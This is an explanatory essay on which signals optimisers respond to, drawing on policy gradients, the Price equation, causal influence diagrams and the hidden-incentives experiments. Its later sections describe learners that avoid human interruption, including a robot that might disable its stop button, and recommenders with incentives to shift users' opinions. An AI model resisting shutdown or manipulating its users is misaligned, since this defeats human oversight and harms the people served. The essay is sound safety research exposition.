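# Which signals an optimiser responds to, and which it merely has available

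## What it means for an optimiser to respond to a signal

An optimiser is a process that scores candidates and keeps or strengthens those that score well. Natural selection is one, because organisms with certain traits leave more offspring than others, and those traits spread. A company that promotes some of its employees is another. So is reinforcement learning, a family of machine-learning methods in which a system makes an attempt, receives a numerical score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Each of these processes has far more information available than it uses. For example, a personnel department can store ten years of door-badge times without any promotion depending on them.

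A signal is a piece of information that varies and could in principle bear on what an optimiser selects. For example, a company's promotion process may have employees' badge times available somewhere in its records, even though no promotion depends on them. Someone predicting what kind of people will run the company in five years can then ignore the badge times, and will predict badly if they treat them as a cause.

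Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic, and their set-up contains all the parts of a learning optimiser. The model reads a question, such as (36 + 22) × 6 with four options, and answers with a letter, eight times per question. The policy, the rule by which the model chooses what to write, is a neural network that gives each possible answer a probability. The grader produces a score, called the reward, which in this experiment depends only on whether the letter is correct. The update rule is the formula that turns the eight answers and their rewards into small changes in the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that fix its behaviour, so that answers with high rewards become more probable. Most of the prompts also contained a hint that another person had suggested a certain option. The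 hint was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and the grader did not use it.

A call centre that promotes two of its twenty agents each year has roughly the same parts. The manager is the grader, the appraisal score is the reward, and the promotion procedure (take the two highest scores) is the update rule. The nearest thing to a policy is the mix of working habits among the agents who become team leaders. The analogy is loose in one respect, because a promotion mainly changes who holds a job, whereas an update changes the model itself.

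### Four conditions

For a signal to shape what an optimiser selects, four things have to be true of it.

1. Something in the process records the signal.
2. The record reaches the grader or the update rule.
3. It changes the scores of some candidates relative to others.
4. That difference survives the update and changes what the optimiser keeps.

"Records" here includes any trace that an optimiser can work on. An animal's coat colour is recorded in this sense because a predator can see it. If nobody monitors an agent's calls and no customer mentions the agent's patience afterwards, that patience leaves the promotion procedure no trace to work on.

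Many signals are available to an optimiser but go unused. The call centre's software logs when each agent starts work, but the manager may never open the log. Similarly, the training software may log how many seconds each answer took, while the grader reads only the letter and the update formula has no term for seconds. A signal can also reach the update rule without passing through the grader. The hint in the arithmetic prompts does this, because the formula uses the probability of each answer given the whole prompt, including the hint.

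The third condition is that the signal must differ between the things being compared. If the manager adds half a point to everybody's appraisal after a good quarter, every score changes but the comparison between agents stays the same. Soubki and colleagues used a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which groups the answers to each question and replaces each reward with an advantage. The advantage measures how much better an answer scored than a baseline, in this case the group's average. When all eight answers earn the same reward, all eight advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question, however much the grader detected.

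Even a real difference in scores can leave the outcome unchanged. If the manager starts to give a small bonus for courtesy, and it lifts one agent from ninth place to seventh, the same two people still get promoted.

The code, or a chart of where information goes, will usually show whether something records a signal and whether that signal reaches the grader. It is harder to tell from a chart whether the signal then makes a difference, because that depends on the other candidates and on the optimiser's state at the time.

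### The counterfactual definition

An optimiser responds to a signal if changing that signal, with all else fixed, would change what the optimiser selects. The four conditions describe the steps by which a change in the signal must affect the selection.

The condition "with all else fixed" matters most. Agents who start early may also be the agents whom customers like, so the promoted agents will tend to be early starters even if promotions depend only on customer ratings. Promotions respond to starting times if altering the times in the database, while leaving the people and their customer ratings alone, would change who gets promoted.

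The size of the change matters too. Half a point for courtesy did not change the promotions, but five points probably would have, so a claim that an optimiser is unresponsive should come with the range of changes it covers. Because reinforcement learning samples its attempts at random, two runs with identical signals can produce different outcomes. We therefore have to compare average outcomes, or the probability of each outcome.

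The case is more awkward when two signals are each sufficient. Suppose two managers both hold a veto and both object to the same agent. If one manager withdraws the objection, the agent still fails, so on a literal reading the procedure responds to neither manager, which is absurd. In *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, Sober (2010) mentions this problem, called overdetermination, as a difficulty for counterfactual accounts of causation generally, and thinks that at most it requires a finer description of the counterfactual. In this example, we can easily provide one by varying one manager's objection in a case where the other has none.

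An optimiser's response to a signal must also be distinguished from the policy's, since either can occur without the other. A finished model may answer differently when the prompt contains a hint, which shows that the policy responds to the hint. The optimiser responded to it only if training strengthened some answers over others because of the hint.

### The policy gradient is a covariance

For one important class of optimisers the definition has an exact mathematical form. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, set out a family of update rules under the name REINFORCE, and the methods that now train language models by reinforcement build on it. Write π(a) for the probability that the policy gives to action a, θ for a parameter of the policy, and R for the reward that the action earns. After each action the rule changes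 the parameter by

Δθ = α × (R − b) × ∇log π(a).

The step size α is a small positive number, and the baseline b is a reference level that must not depend on the action just taken. The last factor, the gradient of the log probability, is the rate at which that action's log probability changes as θ increases. A reward above the baseline therefore moves θ in the direction that makes the action more likely, and a reward below it moves θ the other way.

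What the grader observes about an action affects the update only through the single number R. In Williams's networks, the environment broadcasts this number to every unit. If two answers receive the same reward, the first two factors of the formula are identical for both, even if the grader could observe many differences between them.

To find what the rule does on average, set α to 1 and b to 0 for the moment, and weight each possible step by the probability of the action that triggers it:

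expected update = Σ π(a) R(a) ∇log π(a) = E[R × ∇log π].

By the ordinary rule for differentiating a logarithm, π∇log π equals ∇π, so this sum is also the gradient of the expected reward, Σ π(a)R(a). On average the rule climbs. (It climbs locally: *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), a current textbook treatment, repeats the standard caution that the gradient is only a local direction and guarantees no globally optimal policy.)

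One further fact turns the expression into something more telling. The probabilities of all the actions add up to 1 whatever the value of θ, so when θ changes, the gains and losses in probability cancel. That means Σ∇π = 0, or in other words E[∇log π] = 0. The covariance of two quantities is the mean of their product minus the product of their means, and since one of the means is zero,

E[R × ∇log π] = Cov(R, ∇log π).

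So a parameter moves, on average, only to the extent that reward covaries with the actions that parameter favours. The baseline b drops out of the average because it is multiplied by the same zero.

Two actions are enough to see this at work. Let the policy choose action 1 with probability p and action 0 with probability 1 − p, and let its one parameter be the logit, the quantity θ for which p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). Then ∇log π is 1 − p when the policy takes action 1 and −p when it takes action 0, and the expected update is

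p × R₁ × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × R₀ × (−p) = p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₀).

| Probability of action 1 | Reward for action 1 | Reward for action 0 | Expected update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 5 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 0.999 | 1 | 0 | about 0.001 |

Adding 5 to both actions' rewards doesn't change the expected update, but adding 0.2 to only the worse action's reward narrows the gap between the two and slows learning by a fifth.

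The invariance in the second row holds for the average but can fail in a single run. With rewards of 6 and 5 and no baseline, the rule steps by +3 when it tries action 1 and by −2.5 when it tries action 0, so whichever action the policy takes becomes more probable. Williams describes the result as a kind of biased random walk, which has some chance of settling permanently on the worse action. With a baseline of 5.5, both steps are exactly +0.25. A constant that cancels out of the average can therefore still determine where a single run ends up, which is a practical reason to use advantages instead of raw rewards.

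The rewards in the last row are the same as in the first, but the update has nearly vanished because the policy tries the alternative only once in a thousand attempts. The change in the probability p shrinks even more than the change in the logit. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026), which analyses REINFORCE in games with two actions, gives a drift term with the factor p²(1 − p)², which is about 0.06 when p is 0.5 and about one millionth when p is 0.999. An optimiser can therefore respond to a signal early in training and barely respond to it later, even with the same grader and formula.

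The result in the third row changes if GRPO replaces REINFORCE. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group has four right answers with a reward of 1 and four wrong answers with a reward of 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. If every wrong answer instead gets 0.2, the mean rises to 0.6 and the standard deviation falls to 0.4, so the advantages are still +1 and −1 (ignoring a tiny constant that the formula adds to avoid dividing by zero). The bonus changes the wrong answers' rewards relative to the right ones, but, as with the courtesy bonus, it has no effect on the update. If the grader gave the 0.2 to only two of the four wrong answers, the advantages would change.

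### The same covariance in evolution

Biologists had a formula of this shape twenty years before REINFORCE. George Price published it in 1970, and Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, gives a plain derivation. Let z be some measurable character of an organism, antler length for example, and let w be its relative fitness: the share of the next generation that descends from it, divided by its own share of the present one. Relative fitness averages 1 by construction. The change in the average character from one generation to the next is then

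Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E[w × Δz],

where Δz on the right is the difference between a parent and its offspring. The covariance is the selection term, and the remainder, the transmission term, collects everything that happens because offspring do not exactly resemble their parents.

Suppose half the stags in a herd have 60 cm antlers and half have 40 cm antlers, and the long-antlered stags leave three offspring for every two left by the others. Their relative fitnesses (w) are then 1.2 and 0.8. The average of w × z, where z is antler length, is 52 and the average of z is 50, so the covariance of w and z is 2. If the young resemble their fathers, average antler length goes up by 2 cm.

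The policy gradient is this selection term with reward in place of fitness and ∇log π in place of the character, without the convention that fitness averages 1. Following Price, Gardner also rewrites the covariance as the slope of fitness on the character multiplied by the variance of the character. In the two-action example, the variance of the action is p(1 − p) and the slope is R₁ − R₀, so the formula p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₀) is also the variance multiplied by the slope. Giving both actions 5 points doesn't change the slope, and giving the worse action 0.2 reduces it. At p = 0.999, the slope is still 1 but the variance is only about 0.001.

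Soubki and colleagues derive the equation for language models. They treat each pair of prompt and answer as a member of a population, and define its fitness as its probability after a training step divided by its probability before. A property of the text, such as agreement with a hint, never changes for a given pair, so the transmission term is zero and the covariance accounts for the whole change. The algebra is not specific to genes or networks, and *Quantifying the Selective, Stochastic, and Complementary Drivers of Institutional Evolution* applies it to organisations, using the cultural traits of online communities.

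Gardner stresses that the Price equation is an identity, true of any two populations whose members one can match up as parents and offspring, but that it predicts nothing without a model of where the fitnesses come from. In *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, Frank (2026) derives both the Price equation and the backpropagation used in machine learning from one rule of calculus. Frank similarly argues that the decomposition by itself only describes change, and that a causal reading needs further, counterfactual assumptions. In the REINFORCE formula, the reward is a cause by construction, because changing its value changes the step. But z in Price's equation can be any character, and it may covary with success either because it produces success or because it is correlated with something else that does.

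### Selection of and selection for

Sober (1984) gave this difference its usual name, selection *of* versus selection *for*, and explained it with his son's toy. The toy is a closed cylinder containing a stack of discs, each with smaller holes than the one above. Balls of several sizes start at the top, and shaking the cylinder sends the smallest to the bottom. All balls of the same size are the same colour, and the smallest are black. In a passage reproduced on the blog Hodges' Model (2017), Sober says that the toy selects *for* small balls and not *for* black ones. There is selection *of* both properties, because the balls that reach the bottom are both small and black.

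There is selection for a trait in a population if having the trait causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober, 2008) defines a weaker notion, selection of a trait, which occurs if organisms with the trait are on average fitter than those without it. This second definition does not mention causes. For optimisers in general, "selection for" corresponds to responsiveness. A sieve that lets small black balls fall through responds to their size and not their colour, because they would still fall if they were painted pink but not if they were made larger.

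Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini denied that the distinction applies to a mindless process. They argued in *What Darwin Got Wrong* that when two traits always occur together, natural selection cannot favour one and not the other. Every animal whose heart pumps blood also has a heart that makes a thumping noise, so they concluded that there is no fact about which trait selection was for. Sober answers that "selection for" is an ordinary causal notion, and that his opponents already grant that science can tell causes from correlates. An animal would die if its heart thumped without pumping, but would be unharmed if its heart pumped silently. Biologists make the same kind of comparison when they disable first one and then the other of two genes that always occur together. Fodor had even conceded the case of the toy, which he retold with round and square marbles and a filter with round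 holes. He said the mechanism settles the matter there, because only round marbles can pass. Sober asked why mechanisms in nature should not settle it equally well. His reply seems right, and it applies more strongly to a training run, where people wrote the update rule down.

Sober's toy is misleading in one respect. Luque (2016), in *From Toys to Games*, objects that it makes selection look like a filter. He imagines ten healthy birds arriving on an island with abundant resources, where one pair digests food twice as fast as the others and so has more time to breed. That pair's genes spread even though no bird dies early and no line dies out. Luque therefore keeps Sober's distinction but not the sieve as a model of selection. Reinforcement learning is more like the island than the toy, since an update moves probability from some answers to others and seldom removes any answer altogether.

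The contents of the selected set are therefore poor evidence of what the optimiser responded to. Soubki and colleagues show this in a simulation small enough to compute exactly, with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. Every action has a hidden quality, which alone determines its chance of a reward. Some actions also have a certain trait, and the experimenters set how strongly that trait correlates with quality. With the same reward function throughout, the trait became more common over training when it correlated positively with quality and less common when it correlated negatively. An observer who saw only the trained policies would have concluded that training rewarded the trait in some runs and punished it in others.

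Their arithmetic experiment shows a similar pattern in a real model. The hints were right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90% of the time, depending on the run. After 100 updates, models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every hint, including wrong ones. For models whose hints had been right 10 or 25% of the time, changing the hint had almost no effect on the answer. (With four options, blind guessing is right 25% of the time.) The grader gave a correct answer the same reward whether or not it agreed with the hint, so training did not select for agreement as such. But the accuracy of the hints affected what training produced, because it determined how often agreement and correctness coincided. Whether the optimiser responded to the hints therefore depends on whether the signal being changed is a given answer's agreement with its hint or the overall reliability of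 the hints.

An optimiser can also respond to a signal that has no correlation with what it selects. Suppose the call centre considers for promotion only agents with a clean disciplinary record, and this year all twenty have one. A study of this year's promotions would find no sign that discipline matters, because a record that doesn't vary has zero covariance with promotion. But if an agent who would otherwise have been promoted had received a reprimand, the call centre would have passed them over. Finding out whether an optimiser responds to a signal therefore requires changing the signal itself in an experiment, or at least working out from the mechanism what such a change would do.

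## The view that incentives decide

One way to predict which signals an optimiser will respond to is to ask which ones would help it meet its objective. If the call centre's manager earns a bonus that depends on customer satisfaction, the manager has a reason to read the complaints. But the manager has no reason to open the log of agents' starting times if it reveals nothing about satisfaction that the complaints don't already show. Economists reason similarly about pay contracts. On this view, anyone who knows the objective and what each signal reveals about it can predict what the optimiser will respond to without knowing much else about the optimiser.

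In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) note that a chess player often has an incentive to capture the opponent's queen, and a pilot has an incentive to move to a safe altitude, whether the player or pilot is a person or a program. If we assume that these agents are "smart enough" to do what helps them reach their goals, we can predict their behaviour, though imperfectly, without knowing how they work inside.

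On this view, a good enough optimiser should end up using a signal only when doing so raises its expected score. If a policy ignores a signal that would raise its expected score, some other policy that uses the signal scores higher, and an optimiser that searches well enough will eventually find that policy and keep it. If a policy depends on a signal that cannot raise its score, and consulting the signal takes any resources, such as computing time or a manager's time, a policy that ignores the signal will score higher.

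This view depends heavily on how good the optimiser is. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) concede that perfect rationality is almost always an unrealistic assumption, but they defend it as a limit that behaviour approaches as intelligence increases. The approach is also practical because developers know the objective before training starts, when there is no trained policy to inspect. They can therefore examine a training method as a whole instead of testing each finished model.

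### Causal influence diagrams

These researchers make such predictions precise by drawing the decision problem as a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows stand for causal influence. A decision node represents what the agent chooses, a utility node represents what the agent tries to maximise, and a chance node represents any other variable. An arrow from a variable into a decision node means that the agent observes that variable before choosing.

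Everitt, Ortega and colleagues give the example of a program that recommends how many calories a person should eat (the decision) to improve that person's fitness (the utility). The right number depends on the person's physical activity, a chance node that the program cannot observe. The program observes a step count from a fitness tracker and a rough estimate of walking distance, which the tracker computes from the step count alone.

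The value of information of a variable is the best expected utility the agent can get when it observes the variable, minus the best it can get when it doesn't. The step count has a positive value of information, but the walking distance has none because it is only a noisier version of the step count. Physical activity has a positive value even though the program cannot observe it. This is a useful warning, because an agent may infer such a variable from what it does observe, or find a way of observing it that the diagram left out, like a poker player who peeks at an opponent's cards.

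A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy would, in at least some circumstances, decide differently if something outside the agent changed the variable. The policy is fixed before the change and cannot be revised in response. This is close to the counterfactual definition of responsiveness, but it concerns optimal policies rather than the policy an actual optimiser produces.

Either can occur without the other. Carey and colleagues describe a toy program that predicts a driver's recorded accidents from address and marital status. In their model, race influences where people live, address influences how many accidents get recorded, and age influences how many accidents happen.

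- Race has a response incentive, because changing it would change the address and so the prediction. It has no value of information, because it adds nothing once the program has the address.
- Age has a positive value of information but no response incentive, because nothing the program observes depends on age.
- Marital status has neither, although the program observes it directly.

### Two forecasts

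In a smaller example, an agent must guess whether it will rain tomorrow. The probability of rain is 0.5, and the reward is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. Forecast A is right 90% of the time, whether or not it rains. Forecast B is a copy of A that is reversed at random 20% of the time.

| What the agent observes | Best rule | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|
| Neither forecast | Any guess | 0.5 |
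| A | Follow A | 0.9 |
| A and B | Follow A | 0.9 |
| B | Follow B | 0.74 |

The last figure is the sum of the probabilities of the two ways B can be right. Either A is right and the copyist leaves it unchanged (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72), or A is wrong and the copyist happens to reverse it (0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02).

If the agent already has A, B's value of information is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, and changing B would not change the guess. If A is removed, B's value of information rises to 0.74 − 0.5 = 0.24 and changing B reverses the guess, although B's accuracy is the same as before. Removing one signal can therefore give influence to another that had none.

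Hiding A from the agent doesn't end A's influence either. The copyist still works from A, so reversing A's forecast would reverse B's, and therefore the agent's guess, whether the copyist passes the forecast on unchanged or flips it. In the diagrams' terms, there is still a response incentive on A.

### What the graph can and cannot settle

Often nobody knows the probabilities, but people can still say roughly what causes what. Carey and colleagues prove that for a diagram with one decision, the arrows alone determine whether a response incentive on a variable is possible. It is possible exactly when three conditions hold.

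1. The decision affects the utility.
2. The variable lies upstream of something the agent observes, or is itself something the agent observes.
3. That observation still carries information about the utility once the agent's decision and its other observations are known.

When both forecasts are available, B fails the third condition. B is connected with the rain only through A, so an agent that knows A learns nothing more about the rain from B. If the agent doesn't observe A, B does provide information about the rain and meets all three conditions.

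The proof has two directions, soundness and completeness. Soundness means that if the graph fails the criterion, there is no response incentive, whatever the probabilities and payoffs are. Completeness means that if the graph meets the criterion, at least one choice of probabilities and payoffs produces a response incentive, though others may not.

A signal can meet the criterion without actually influencing the agent's guess. If B is a second forecaster instead of a copyist, works independently of A and is right 80% of the time, it meets the criterion because it carries information about the rain that A lacks. But when A predicts rain and B predicts a dry day, the chance of rain is still 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%, so the agent should follow A whatever B predicts.

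Everitt, Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that their graphical criteria can overstate incentives in this way. They cite a 1995 theorem by Meek, which shows that if a graph allows two variables to depend on each other, almost every choice of probabilities makes them do so. They suggest that the result could probably be adapted to incentives. The second forecaster gives reason to doubt this, because B has no influence at any accuracy between 10% and 90%, a range too wide to be a rare coincidence. B and the rain do depend on each other, as the theorem suggests, but the agent can only answer "rain" or "dry", and the dependence is too weak to change its answer. If the agent instead had to state a probability of rain and was rewarded for the accuracy of that probability, B would matter. After a forecast of rain from A, the best answer would be 97% if B agreed and 69% if it didn't.

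The other half of the prediction, that optimisers ignore signals that don't help them, also needs qualifying. With neither forecast available, the agent could guess "rain" whenever the newspaper arrives late and do no worse, so a policy that responds to the newspaper can still be optimal. The absence of a response incentive guarantees only that some optimal policy ignores the variable. In the accident example, Carey and colleagues conclude only that an optimal predictor *can* ignore marital status. To conclude that it will, one has to assume that using a useless signal has some disadvantage.

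The size of an incentive also matters. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, lists as a limitation that the graph shows only whether there is an incentive to respond, not how large it is. The arithmetic experiment with hints, by Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, illustrates why size matters. A model that can only guess doubles its score, from 25% to 50%, by following hints that are right half the time, and gains nothing from hints that are right 25% of the time. The trained models behaved accordingly. Hints that are right only 10% of the time are also useful, because a model that avoids the hinted option and guesses among the other three will be right 30% of the time instead of 25%. But the models trained on those hints hardly responded to them. The gain of 5 percentage points was apparently too small, or too hard to find, for them to learn in 100 updates.

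Most learning systems make many decisions, and the theory for such systems is less developed. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) proved that a criterion Nilsson and Lauritzen proposed in 2000 is complete, which made it the first criterion for value of information proven complete for several decisions. The diagram also has to be correct. According to *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, incentives often cannot be inferred from less information than such a diagram contains.

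### An incentive to change one's own inputs

The same diagrams also show which parts of its surroundings an agent could gain by influencing, not just which ones it responds to. Carey and colleagues consider a social media algorithm that selects posts to get as many clicks as possible. The posts affect users' opinions, which affect later clicks, so there is a causal path from the decision through the users' opinions to the utility. The algorithm may therefore have an incentive to change people's opinions, for instance because it is easier to predict what emotional users will click on. They propose rewarding the algorithm for the clicks predicted by a model of the users' *original* opinions, so that it would gain nothing by changing them.

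In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) devised experiments to test whether a learning algorithm would act on such an incentive. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs caused by the system's own behaviour. A recommender that learns to predict clicks can improve its accuracy by predicting better, or by making its audience easier to predict, perhaps by driving away the users whose clicks are hard to predict. Such shifts can be harmless or even the system's whole purpose, as when a collision alarm prevents the crashes it predicts.

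Krueger and colleagues distinguish three things that the word "incentive" tends to cover. An incentive for some behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would learn the behaviour more often than chance, and otherwise it is *hidden*. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way. A learner may fail to pursue an incentive because it had too little training or was unlucky, so the researchers made their test problems extremely simple. They call these problems unit tests, after the small checks that programmers run on single pieces of code.

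The first unit test is a prediction problem. At each step the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, and its loss is the squared error, so predicting zero for both minimises the expected loss at that step. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will have no variance at the next step and will be perfectly predictable. A prediction just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the first number's whole variance from the expected error at the next step. If that variance is greater than 0.25, predicting this way lowers the total error in the long run. A learner fails the test to the extent that it makes such predictions.

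The second unit test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past self. In each round it cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on its current action and its previous one, which it cannot observe.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the present reward by half a point and raises the next round's by a full point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −1/2. The experimenters set the discount rate to zero, so the learner is supposed to count only the present reward, and it passes the test if it defects. Defection is the desired result because cooperation here stands for any sacrifice that an agent makes now to change what it will face later.

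### Which learners passed

Simple learners passed both tests. The learner was stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts its predictions to reduce the current error, in the prediction problem and REINFORCE in the dilemma. The covariance formula shows why REINFORCE should defect here. While the policy stays the same, each action is an independent random draw, so the point the agent earns for having cooperated last time is uncorrelated with its current action. That point drops out of the average update, which then reflects only the half point the agent loses by cooperating.

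Krueger and colleagues then added meta-learning, in which an outer learning process adjusts an inner one. They mainly used population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. After each interval of T steps, it replaces the 20% of learners that performed worst on the last step with copies of learners from the best 20%, then randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. Neither the rewards nor the inner learners' update rules changed, but large populations often failed both tests. Failures were more common with larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, and with shorter intervals, which give the outer process more chances to copy it.

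Population-based training failed even with T = 1, when the outer process looks no further ahead than the inner learner, so a longer horizon can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suggest that the outer process also exploits a correlation between successive rounds. A learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated in the previous round, so it tends to have a high score now. A learner that switches to defecting earns 1/2 once and then −1/2 in every later round, which puts it below the cooperators, which earn 0.

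They ran two control experiments to distinguish between these explanations. One replaced population-based training with an outer REINFORCE process that maximised the total reward of the last T steps. The other used Q-learning without an outer process. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from past rewards and usually takes the action with the higher estimate.

| Learner in the dilemma | Result | Result with context swapping |
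|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE alone | Passes | – |
| REINFORCE inside population-based training | Often fails with large populations, even at T = 1 | Near the baseline, but up to 20% cooperation with 10 learners and T = 1 |
| REINFORCE inside an outer REINFORCE process | Fails only when T is greater than 1 | Swapping still effective |
| Q-learning alone, from a special starting point | Fails in 10 of 30 runs | No failures |

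The outer REINFORCE process supports the first explanation, since it needed more than one step to find the benefit of cooperating. Q-learning supports the second. An agent that mostly repeats its last action will record rewards for cooperating mainly after it has cooperated, and rewards for defecting mainly after it has defected. It therefore compares 0 for cooperating with −1/2 for defecting, even though defecting would earn half a point more after either previous action. In the failed runs the two estimates stayed close together, and the agent kept cooperating in runs of 50,000 steps. This result needs some caution, because the experimenters had to give the agent one invented memory of defecting for a reward of −1/2 and start it as if it had just cooperated. Without that preparation it always learned to defect.

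### How well the mitigation worked

The last column of the table refers to a remedy that Krueger and colleagues call context swapping. They run several copies of the environment and move every learner to a different copy at each step. If a learner cooperates, the extra point goes to the next learner to arrive, which is a competitor, so there is no incentive for the outer process to favour cooperation. In both unit tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of the simple learners, except in the small populations with very short intervals.

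Context swapping did not work in a more elaborate simulation of news recommendation, in which ten types of user chose among ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever the recommender put at the top, and used the service more if the top article suited them. Over 20 trials, recommenders with population-based training became accurate sooner than those without it, and changed both the mix of users and the users' interests faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user. Context swapping made no noticeable difference to these shifts, and without population-based training it mainly slowed learning. The researchers think it is unsuitable here because the copies of the environment diverge, so a learner moved to a new copy may face an audience that needs different recommendations.

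The simulation is weaker evidence than the unit tests. The recommenders were designed so that they would change their audience with or without an outer process, so the experiment can show only that population-based training increased the effect. Population-based training caused more shift than the baseline only when accuracy was above 60%, and at low accuracy it caused less. This pattern held across other settings only if the user types started out roughly equally common and the mix of users changed faster than their interests.

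### Hidden from one learner, found by another

These results count against the view that incentives decide. REINFORCE alone and REINFORCE inside population-based training played the same game with the same rewards, so both stood to gain equally from cooperating. Yet REINFORCE alone defected, while the version inside population-based training often cooperated. Greater intelligence would not have closed this gap, because by definition a hidden incentive stays hidden even from a learner with unlimited capacity and training. "Smart enough" is therefore ambiguous, since a short-sighted learner can become extremely good at maximising its present reward without ever finding out what cooperation would earn it later.

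A defender can answer that the diagram was wrong. If the learner counts only the present reward, then only the present reward belongs in the utility node, and cooperating now does not increase that reward. This is correct, and the corrected diagram predicts what REINFORCE did. But choosing the right diagram requires looking at the learning algorithm, so the defender has to give up part of the original claim that the objective would be enough.

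The better reply is that a short-sighted learner is rarely the only optimiser. Population-based training selects whole policies, so the decision in its diagram should be the choice of policy. A policy fixes both the previous action and the present one, so cooperation earns 0 and defection earns −1/2, even if the score is a single round's reward. The outer process can therefore respond to an incentive that the inner learner cannot, and with large populations it often did. A person can also act as an outer optimiser. A developer who trains ten recommenders and keeps the one with the best figures after six months is selecting on effects that no single training step took into account.

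This reply seems right but incomplete. It makes an incentive a good reason for suspicion even when the current learner ignores it. But an outer optimiser can only select among the candidates it has, and small populations often contained no learner cooperative enough to copy.

The reply also doesn't cover Q-learning, which had no outer process and still cooperated in a third of its runs, against the incentive its designers gave it. To explain those runs, we have to look at how the algorithm computes its estimates. We have to do the same when Q-learning and its close relative Sarsa learn different behaviour from the same rewards because something overrides their actions.

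## The view that the update rule decides

An update rule uses only part of what happens during training. Two learners with the same data and rewards can respond to different things if their update rules use different quantities. On this view, we predict what an optimiser will respond to by checking which quantities appear in its update rule.

Some of the clearest cases come from research on interruptions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is outside in the rain, a person has to shut it down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. A trip outside is therefore worth only 0.5 on average, ignoring travel time, and the robot earns more by staying indoors. The person only wanted to keep the robot dry, but the robot learns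 to avoid the more important job. A similar robot might learn to disable the button that stops it.

Their solution starts by treating an interruption as a temporary replacement of the robot's own actions, rather than as an event in its surroundings. They call a learner safely interruptible if, however often people have interrupted it, it ends up behaving in the way that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

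### One term in the formula

Q-learning has this property and Sarsa lacks it, although the two algorithms are almost identical. Both keep a table of estimates. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total reward that follows if the agent takes action a in situation s, where each further step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. After every action, both algorithms move the estimate for that action towards a target:

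target = R + γ × (estimated value of the next situation).

The Q-learning and Sarsa update rules differ in the last term. Q-learning uses the highest estimate among the actions available in the next situation. Sarsa uses the estimate for the action that the agent actually takes next, even if an operator forced that action.

Orseau and Armstrong show the consequence in an example with two situations and γ = 0.5. In the first situation, action b earns a reward of 0.9 and keeps the agent there, while action a earns 1 and leads to the second situation. In the second, action a earns 1 again, but at least half the time an operator interrupts and forces action b, which earns 0.

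Without interruptions, always taking a is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and always taking b is worth 1.8. When the operator interrupts, Q-learning still ranks a above b. Its target for a in the first situation uses the highest estimate in the second, which is the estimate for a, and the forced b's don't lower that estimate. Sarsa's target includes the forced actions, so going to the second situation is worth less than 1.75. The Sarsa agent therefore settles on b and never enters the second situation, where the operator could interrupt it.

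A small change to Sarsa fixes this. When computing the target, the algorithm uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the operator forced. Orseau and Armstrong call the result Safe Sarsa and prove that it is safely interruptible. The proofs for Safe Sarsa and Q-learning assume a finite environment in which the agent tries every action in every situation infinitely often. Constant interruption would stop the agent from exploring, so interruptions may become near-certain only gradually.

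The property does not require a simple learner. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker version of it for an idealised agent that learns to act well in every deterministic computable environment. No real computer could run this agent. They leave open whether the same is possible for methods that search directly over policies, such as REINFORCE.

### When the executed action differs from the chosen one

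Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend this analysis beyond interruptions. The standard model of reinforcement learning, a Markov decision process, consists of states, actions, rewards, a discount factor and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Langlois and Everitt add the probability that the agent executes action a in state s given its policy π, which gives a modified-action Markov decision process.

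An agent's behaviour can differ from its policy. Suppose a robot's policy is to drive forward with probability 0.9 and stop with probability 0.1, but a safety system turns half of the forward moves into stops. The robot then drives forward with probability 0.45 and stops with probability 0.55. Langlois and Everitt call the original probabilities the virtual policy and the resulting ones the empirical policy. The same model covers damaged motors and errors introduced by compressing a policy to fit on small hardware.

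Several common training objectives have the same solution when there are no modifications, so it makes no difference which one an algorithm uses. Modifications can make their solutions differ. Langlois and Everitt compare four algorithms.

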